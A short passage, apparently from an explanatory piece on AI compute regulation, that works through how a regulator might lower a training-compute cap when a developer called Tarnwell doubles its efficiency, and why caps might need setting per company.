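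The size of the cap reduction matters as well. With the method, Tarnwell can do as much with 10^24 FLOP as it previously could with 2 × 10^24. If the regulator relied on the preprint's 30%, it would lower the cap to 7 × 10^23, and Tarnwell's effective compute would still be 1.4 × 10^24. If it used the 50% from Tarnwell's logs, it would lower the cap to 5 × 10^23 and cancel the gain. Developers that had adopted the method less successfully would then have less effective compute than before, so the regulator might have to adjust each company's cap separately.
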